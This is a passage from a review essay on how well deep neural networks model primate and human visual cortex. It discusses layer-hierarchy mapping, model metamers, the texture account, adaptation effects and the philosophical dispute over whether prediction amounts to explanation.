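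A voxel could draw on any position, layer and channel, where a channel is one of the numbers that a layer computes at each position. Fitting a separate weight for every combination would leave the model very poorly determined, so Yang and colleagues factorised the choice. For voxel i, the model learns a position in the image, a weight ω_il for each layer l, and a number αᵢ between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between local and whole-image features. The layer weights add up to one. The model first combines the features:

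vᵢ = Σ_l ω_il [(1 − αᵢ) p_il + αᵢ g_l]

Here p_il is layer l's output at the chosen position, and g_l is the layer's summary of the whole image. Channel 12 in one layer may not represent the same thing as channel 12 in another, so the model learns a transformation for each layer that maps its channels to a shared set. The prediction is then the usual weighted sum, wᵢ·vᵢ + bᵢ.

The position, the layer weights and αᵢ all depend on the voxel's location in the brain, and the model is designed so that neighbouring voxels tend to get similar values. Colouring each voxel by its most heavily weighted layer maps the network's layers onto the cortex.

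To compare these pictures, Yang and colleagues computed each voxel's average depth in a network with L layers:

depthᵢ = Σ_l ω_il (l − 1)/(L − 1)

Depth is 0 for the first layer and 1 for the last. They assigned V1 an ideal depth of 0, V2 and V3 0.33, the occipital place area (OPA) 0.66 and the extrastriate body area (EBA) 1. They then fitted a line to the learned depths. A slope of 1 means the learned depths follow this order perfectly, and 0 means they don't follow it at all.

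| Hierarchy slope in Yang and colleagues | Small | Base | Large | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (pictures with captions) | – | 0.50 | 0.53 | – |
| ImageNet classifier | – | 0.39 | 0.27 | – |
| SAM (outlining objects) | – | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| DINOv2 (images without labels) | – | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| MAE (filling in hidden patches) | – | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| MoCo v3 (images without labels) | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 | – |

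CLIP followed the assumed order best. Its last layer mapped mostly to the body area, while the last layers of the ImageNet classifier and SAM mapped to intermediate parts of the visual cortex. Larger versions of the other networks generally had lower slopes, although the large MAE was an exception.

CLIP's slope rose slightly with size, but the larger version was also trained on about seven times as much data. Two other CLIP models were the same size but were trained on different amounts of data. The slope was 0.11 for the one trained on 1.4 million examples and 0.32 for the one trained on 14 million. More data therefore made CLIP's layers follow the order more closely. It also improved the predictions, raising the average R² from 0.083 to 0.117.

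The maps contain information that the prediction scores lack. The large CLIP and the largest MAE both had an average R² of 0.132, but their slopes were 0.53 and 0.20, respectively.

The channel weights wᵢ give a second way to read the networks. Yang and colleagues grouped voxels with similar weights into 20 clusters, which largely matched known brain areas. They could then find the network features related to a given area. For example, the channels that best predicted the fusiform face area (FFA) highlighted faces in photographs, and in DINOv2 the same channels highlighted the faces of both people and fish. This suggests what the channels represent, but the researchers did not remove them to test whether the network could still recognise faces without them.

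Yang and colleagues also suggest that networks with a more brain-like order of layers keep their features better when they learn a new task. They trained four networks further on small sets of skin or satellite images and measured how well the networks still predicted brain responses. Among the base versions, training on satellite images lowered R² from 0.131 to 0.112 for CLIP, from 0.128 to 0.113 for MAE, and from 0.128 to 0.082 for DINOv2. But the base DINOv2 had a higher slope than the base MAE (0.41 against 0.32), so the order of the layers cannot explain why DINOv2 changed so much more.

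### Network, brain or fitting method

The differences between networks in these maps probably reflect the networks, because the brain data and the fitting method were the same for every network. Other parts of the maps depend on the people scanned. With both CLIP and the ImageNet classifier, the face area stood out in one person's maps but was missing from those of the other two people.

A map can look smooth partly because the fitting method is biased toward choosing similar layers for neighbouring voxels, so the smoothness is not independent evidence about the cortex. Because adjacent layers predict almost equally well, this bias can also make the choice of layer for a voxel look more certain without adding any evidence about that voxel.

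Another problem with the slope is that it measures depth relative to the length of the network. If V1 matches layer 2 and the body area matches layer 10, their depths are 0.09 and 0.82 in a 12-layer network, but 0.03 and 0.23 in a 40-layer network. The slope would fall from about 0.73 to 0.21 even if the matching layers computed exactly the same features. The base networks in the table have 12 layers and the larger versions have up to 40, so the lower slopes of the larger networks may mean only that they have many extra layers that are not needed to predict the brain.

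Finally, the researchers themselves chose the order of the areas. The place area and the body area respond to different things, and neither is obviously a later stage than the other. St-Yves and colleagues' branched network also predicted V1 to V4 without a shared sequence of stages. A low slope therefore shows that a network's layers do not line up with the chosen order, but not that the network is organised less like a brain. Repeating the analysis with other orders, without the smoothness constraint and with networks of equal length would show which differences remain.

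## Where networks and brains differ, and the dispute over explanation

A network can predict brain responses well and still differ from the brain in ways that everyday photographs do not reveal. Some researchers therefore design tests to find these differences. Their results bear on a long-running dispute over whether a network that predicts responses in the visual cortex also explains how the cortex works.

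### Images that match only for the network

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical if they affect the eye's three types of cone equally. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. Feather and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for neural networks. A model metamer is an image that produces the same activity in one layer of a network as a given photograph does, although its pixels are different. To make one, they started from noise and adjusted the image x to reduce

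‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖

where x₀ is the photograph and g(x) is the layer's activity. Feature accentuation uses the same kind of distance to keep an image close to a photograph, but here reducing the distance is the only goal.

Every network that compresses its input has metamers. A colour image 224 pixels on a side consists of 150,528 numbers. If a layer has 1,000 outputs, a tiny change to the image in any of at least 149,528 independent directions leaves those outputs almost unchanged. The human visual system also discards information, so a network matches it in this respect only if both discard the same information.

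Metamers are images generated to produce nearly the same responses in a network as a natural image does. Those made from the late layers of leading networks were often unrecognisable to people. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise, which suggests that each network is insensitive to some image differences that affect both people and other networks. Changes to the networks made their metamers easier to recognise but did not eliminate the difference between networks and people. A network's score on brain benchmarks poorly predicted how recognisable its metamers were.

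A metamer is also a strict test of an encoding model. If f is the layer that supplies the features, then f(x) = f(x₀), so for every voxel

w·f(x) + b = w·f(x₀) + b

whatever the weights are. A more flexible readout would not help either, since it would receive the same input for both images. If a brain area responds differently to the two, the layer lacks something that the area responds to, and more brain data for fitting cannot supply it. But Feather and colleagues tested what people recognise, not how their brains respond. The two images must have different effects somewhere in the brain, but the behavioural results do not show where.

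*MAME* uses people's judgements to guide the search for metamers. It finds that people and networks agree well on high-level image features, as in earlier work with networks trained to resist small changes, but differ on low-level ones. One possible reason for the difference is that the first-layer filters of ResNet-50 cover only 7 × 7 pixels, too few to detect gradual changes across an image.

### Predicting the network from the brain

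Muzellec and Kar (2026) reversed the usual test and predicted a network's units from the responses of monkey neurons. They found that these predictions were less accurate than predictions of neurons from units (Mineault, 2026, *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*).

The usual test cannot reveal this asymmetry, because a network's score does not fall when it has features that the brain lacks. Suppose a layer has four independent units with equal variance, and every recorded neuron responds to some mixture of the first two. A linear readout can predict every neuron perfectly by giving the other two units weights of zero. When the neurons are used to predict the units instead, they explain all of the variance in the first two and none in the other two, an average of only 50% per unit.

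Part of the asymmetry could come from the recordings, because neurons are noisy and units are not. Suppose a unit and a neuron carry the same signal, with a variance of 1, and the neuron's averaged response also contains noise with a variance of 0.25. After correction for the noise ceiling, the unit predicts the neuron perfectly, but the neuron explains only 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the unit's variance. Ten such neurons with independent noise would together explain 98%. A small sample of neurons can also lower the reverse score, since a unit may match neurons that the electrodes missed. Predicting one monkey's neurons from another's in both directions is a useful control, because noise and missing neurons affect that comparison too.

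Neurons predicted the units of adversarially trained networks better than those of ordinary networks. Noise in the neurons does not easily explain this difference, because it affects both predictions. Mineault suggests that ordinary networks find many brittle features that brains do not use. Alternatively, adversarial training may leave a network's activity with fewer dimensions, which would make it easier to predict from almost anything.

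Mineault concludes that networks represent more dimensions than brains do. The asymmetry alone supports a narrower claim, that networks have dimensions that the recorded neurons lack. IT neurons probably also have dimensions that networks lack, since networks explain only about half of the neurons' variance. Both claims are compatible with the small set of axes that Chen and Bonner found in networks and in human brains because, as Mineault points out, Chen and Bonner's measures favour axes with high variance.

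Brains may also balance detail and stability differently from networks. Mineault cites recordings by Stringer and colleagues (2019), in which the variance along the kth-ranked axis of mouse V1 responses fell as 1/k^α, with α close to 1. Kong and colleagues (2022) found a similar value in macaque V1. Stringer and colleagues argue that this value is a compromise, because a smaller α would give fine axes so much variance that a tiny change to the image could change the response abruptly, while a larger α would reduce the information the responses could carry about the image.

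### How one area relates to the others

Standard benchmarks compare a network with one brain area at a time. *Only Brains Align with Brains* also tests whether a layer that matches one visual area, such as V1, relates to the other visual areas as that area does. The data came from ten people who watched 1,000 three-second video clips three times each and another 102, reserved for testing, ten times each. The researchers compared 47 image and video networks with 19 visual areas.

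On the usual measures, several very different networks did about equally well. V-JEPA 2, which learns from videos without labels, had the highest overall scores. CLIP and a network trained to recover the three-dimensional layout of scenes were close behind. With ridge regression, the best networks predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's responses did in almost every area. This standard is lenient because a single person's scans are noisy, and the average of nine people's responses predicts the tenth person's considerably better. With RSA, the networks had more room to improve, so the researchers relied mainly on that measure.

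They then computed an alignment pattern for each area. For area r in one person, this is the list of its RSA scores M with each of the N areas in another person:

α_r = [M(r, 1), M(r, 2), …, M(r, N)]

A network layer has the same kind of pattern, and the correlation between the two lists measures their similarity. This table uses invented numbers to show how two networks can score equally on V1 but have different patterns.

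| Match to another person's areas | V1 | V2 | V4 | Face area | Correlation with V1's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's V1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Network A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Network B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

In the real data, each area had a distinctive pattern that varied little between people. For six areas, including V1, V2 and V3, the pattern also resembled a map of anatomical connections from 1,065 other people more than chance would predict. No network's patterns resembled people's as closely as those of different people resembled each other. The V-JEPA networks did poorly in most areas despite their high ordinary scores. Requiring a network to tie with the best on both measures left far fewer candidates for most areas.

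The researchers argue that a good model of V1 should not predict later areas nearly as well as it predicts V1. However, a correlation does not measure how steeply the scores fall. A network with scores of 0.60, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.51 would also correlate perfectly with V1's pattern in the table, although it predicts the face area almost as well as it predicts V1. The test can therefore miss the kind of mismatch that motivated it. It may also underrate some networks, because the researchers chose each layer for its match to one area, and another layer might have had a better pattern.

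### Texture or form

Networks and brains differ in many ways, so the successful predictions may depend on something simpler than shared object recognition. An August 2026 study, *Shared texture-like representations, not global form*, attributes the match between networks and brains to texture. It notes that more accurate networks do not reliably predict neural responses better, although many researchers treat good predictions as evidence that networks and brains recognise objects by similar computations.

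Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, made a similar claim from EEG recordings. They used a network called VGG-19 to turn photographs into textures. For one layer, let F_im be the output of filter i at position m. The Gram matrix

G_ij = Σ_m F_im F_jm

records how strongly filters i and j respond together, but not where. Adjusting a random image until its Gram matrices match those of a photograph gives an image with similar textures and no recognisable object.

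Loke and colleagues showed 57 people 200 pictures in three versions: the original, the texture, and the object cut out from its background. Each version appeared 20 times, for a tenth of a second each time. They used five network architectures to predict the table of differences between EEG responses, and tested the predictions on 15 people and 100 pictures left out of the fitting. When people viewed the originals, features computed from the textures predicted the EEG almost as well as features computed from the originals. The match was closest when people viewed the textures themselves. Both results held for all five architectures.

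However, the method favors networks. VGG-19 produced the textures, so they preserve the features that such a network computes and may leave out features that only the brain uses. The brief presentations may also have reduced the contribution of slower processing.

A texture account may fit the early visual areas and the first part of the response better than it fits later processing. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used monkey neurons to guide two image generators, one emphasising texture and the other objects. Neurons in V1 and V4 aligned more with the texture-based generator. Many neurons in posterior IT responded equally well to images from both, and their alignment with objects emerged later in the response.

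Networks and people are both sensitive to texture, but they can sort textures differently. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, clustered 5,640 images by their Gram matrices in 12 networks. They compared the clusters with 47 classes that people had labelled with words such as "striped", "bumpy" and "woven". Clusters from the best layer captured only about 2.7 of a possible 5.5 bits of information about the classes.

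Networks with higher Brain-Score results were no better at this. The correlation between the two was −0.17 for the overall neural score and −0.23 for V1, neither of which was significant. With 12 networks, a correlation has to be about 0.58 or more to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. All 12 were convolutional classifiers, so the result may not extend to other kinds of network.

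### Responses that change when the image does not

Most networks give the same output every time for the same image, but brain responses also depend on what came before. After someone watches steady motion, a still object can seem shifted in the opposite direction. Kar (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, used this illusion to separate where an object seems to be from where it is in the image. He recorded from macaque IT and ran matching tests with people. The position he decoded from IT neurons shifted in the same way as people's reports, although the pixels had not changed.

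Feedforward, recurrent and video networks all encoded the object's position accurately, but none reproduced the shift. When Kar changed the networks' features the way adaptation had changed the IT responses, similar shifts appeared. The features could therefore produce the effect, but the networks lacked a way for recent experience to alter them.

A neuron's preferences can also change within a single response. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes neurons in macaque face areas that at first respond to images of any object and then quickly become selective for faces. Units in standard networks have fixed preferences. An fMRI encoding model could miss this difference because it predicts one number that combines the early and late parts of the response.

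### What a score on photographs can test

Bowers and colleagues (2023) argue that such differences undermine the claim that networks are good models of human vision. The case for networks, as they describe it, is that networks classify photographs more accurately than other models and best predict both people's errors and brain responses. They object that these results come from image sets that do not test which features produce the good predictions.

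The objection depends on shape, texture, colour and setting varying together in photographs. As the example of two correlated features showed, a model can then predict well while relying partly on the wrong one. This part of the argument is well supported. In real recordings, Loke and colleagues found that images with no recognisable object supplied almost all of the networks' predictive power.

A model can score well on ordinary photographs through features that merely accompany the right ones, but researchers have also tested models with altered and synthesised images. Bashivan and colleagues controlled monkey neurons with synthesised images. Cowley and colleagues raised or lowered neural responses by slightly altering photographs, and Ding and colleagues confirmed a new kind of tolerance in mouse V1. In each case, researchers used a model to specify an image in advance, and the neurons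 could have failed to respond as predicted. These experiments make it much harder for a model to succeed without the right features.

Bowers and colleagues also claim that networks account for almost none of the findings from psychological experiments, which vary one property at a time. Their examples include texture bias, the tendency of some classifiers to identify objects by texture where people use shape. Model metamers and Kar's illusion support this criticism. Prokop's finding that leading models of V1 only partly reproduce classical results also supports it, but even partial success makes "almost none" too strong for V1. The successes with synthesised images concern neurons, so they do not answer the criticism about what people perceive.

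Bowers and colleagues conclude from these premises that researchers should build models to explain controlled experiments instead of competing for the best predictions. Researchers can accept this advice and still use networks, because they can run the same experiments on networks as on people.

### Networks as a language for hypotheses

The journal published 29 commentaries alongside the article. In one, *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) agree that an ideal model has to account for designed experiments as well as natural conditions. They argue that networks are well suited to this because, unlike psychological theories, they perform visual tasks and make a prediction for any image. On this view, when one network fails, the failure counts against that network and helps researchers build the next.

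Doerig and colleagues (2023) develop this view into a research programme they call neuroconnectionism. They draw on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a programme has a core that experiments cannot directly refute, and that scientists should judge it by whether it is progressive, meaning that it keeps producing new insights. The core of neuroconnectionism is the use of networks to express theories of how the brain computes. Particular networks, each with its own architecture, training task and images, can be falsified. Doerig and colleagues review how the programme has responded to past challenges and judge it highly progressive.

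This reply answers the claim that a list of failures refutes the approach. But it also means that a high score for one network is weak support for the approach, because a sufficiently large network can approximate almost any relationship between images and responses. A prediction that nobody would otherwise have made, and that later proves correct, is better evidence. Bao and colleagues' discovery of new areas in monkey IT meets that standard. The resemblance between network units and mouse V1 neurons does not, because researchers noticed it after finding the neurons.

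Cao and Yamins defend the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. Two systems that both solve a hard enough task should therefore work alike, which gives some researchers a further reason to expect networks to explain the brain. The platonic representation hypothesis similarly holds that networks trained on large, varied data converge on the same representations. Mineault points out that if this were literally true of the brain, neuroscientists could simply wait for better networks.

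The plateau in brain scores is evidence against the simplest version of both ideas. *Only Brains Align with Brains* offers the explanation that networks and brains may share general-purpose features suited to the strong regularities of natural scenes while solving the task itself in different ways. In a November 2026 debate in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, Mineault still treats convergence as the default and argues that researchers should study where capable networks and brains diverge. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are divided over whether large models that predict brain responses will help them understand the brain.

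### What would count as an explanation

Part of the disagreement is about what "explain" means, so two researchers can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a network explains vision. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that this question is badly posed. Some philosophers think an explanation has to describe the causes at work in a system, so a network that differs from the brain in many details explains little. Others think a simplified model explains a system if it gives insight into how the system is organised, even when much of the detail is wrong.

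What the network is supposed to explain also matters. A model of how neurons in IT respond to photographs is not necessarily a model of how people categorise objects. Colaço and colleagues therefore regard texture bias as an objection to using particular networks to explain human categorisation, not to networks in general.

The most useful demand made of encoding models is that researchers specify which properties of the network the brain is supposed to share. Nobody claims that a layer has as many units as a visual area has neurons. Some researchers claim that the order of the layers corresponds to the order of the visual areas, but reject the idea that the brain learns the way the network does. Experiments can test specific claims like these. St-Yves and colleagues' branched network is evidence against using prediction scores to infer a shared order of processing. Colaço and colleagues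 cite an experiment by Sexton and Love, who fed brain activity into a network and found that even activity from early visual areas supported recognition only when it entered at a high layer.

A model may also explain only part of a phenomenon. Physiologists explain the nerve impulse with several incomplete models, including models of ion channels and of membrane voltage. Similarly, a network might show which features are useful for seeing without showing how the cortex computes or learns them.

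Many people object that nobody understands the networks themselves. Colaço and colleagues separate this objection from a problem with the mapping, the regression that links units to neurons. Compact models such as Cowley and colleagues' dot detector make the network easier to understand, but they do not show what a fitted weight means when many other sets of weights would predict equally well. Solving that problem requires a better-justified mapping or an experiment that distinguishes between those sets of weights.

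*Only Brains Align with Brains* makes a practical distinction between tools and models. An accurate network is a good tool for choosing images or planning an experiment, whether or not it works like the brain, but calling it a model of how the visual cortex computes requires stronger evidence. Serre and Pavlick argue in *Neuron* that the main challenge is to move from prediction to explanation by linking what a model computes to the mechanisms behind neural activity. Neurobriefs' *Can ChatGPT-Style AI Crack the Brain?* (2026), a blog post about a *Neuron* article on the same subject, likewise describes AI as a very good tool that probably won't do the understanding for us.

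Language researchers disagree about the same inference. In *No country for old linguists*, Murphy (2026) accepts that a match between language models and the brain can narrow the possible mechanisms, but argues that it cannot identify one. He criticises colleagues who acknowledge this limit and then conclude that the models might provide a fully mechanistic account of language.

### Damaging a network to see what it uses

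Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Representation with a capital 'R'*, propose a test that goes beyond prediction. A model would specify which information later stages read out, and researchers would then disrupt that information and see what fails. This matters because information can be present in an area's activity without the rest of the brain using it. For example, researchers can decode houses and chairs from face-selective areas, but this does not show that those areas help people recognise houses.

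They demonstrate the idea with the average response of the right fusiform face area (FFA) in one person from NSD. Both of their encoding models use the same layer of AlexNet, but one is an ordinary ridge regression and the other is a lasso regression that allows only positive weights. The lasso model therefore relies on fewer units and cannot use a unit's activity to predict a weaker response. The two models predicted responses to 1,000 new images about equally well.

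Prince and colleagues then switched off the 1% of units with the largest weights in each model, about 41 of 4,096, and measured how much worse AlexNet became at recognising each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The losses for the two models correlated at only 0.149. The categories worst affected by switching off the positive model's units included trombones and balance beams, whose photographs often contain faces, while those worst affected by switching off the ridge regression model's units included container ships and poles.

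A likely reason is that ridge regression can give a large negative weight to a unit that responds to ships. The unit's activity then helps predict a weak FFA response, although the unit has nothing to do with recognising faces. The positive model cannot do this because it allows only positive weights. It also fits the way AlexNet works, since AlexNet's units pass on only positive signals.

The demonstration shows that two encoding models with nearly the same accuracy can imply different functions for a brain area. It does not show which model is right, because the damage was to AlexNet. Brain injuries, magnetic stimulation of the cortex in people and the silencing of neurons in animals can provide comparable evidence from brains. If damage to the FFA impairs recognition of faces but not ships, the positive model is closer to the truth. Such data are scarce, and most methods affect far more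 tissue than a few selected units.

Researchers can also disrupt the system from outside by choosing the image. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, 2026), by Prince, Wang and colleagues, tested leading networks that had seemed to predict neural responses equally well. The team used each network to synthesise series of images meant to drive a monkey neuron to 11 firing rates, some far beyond its normal range. When the monkeys saw the images, some networks' predictions proved more accurate than others'. This test can rule out a model of the neuron's preferences that a test with ordinary photographs would not, but it does not reveal what the rest of the brain does with the neuron's signal.
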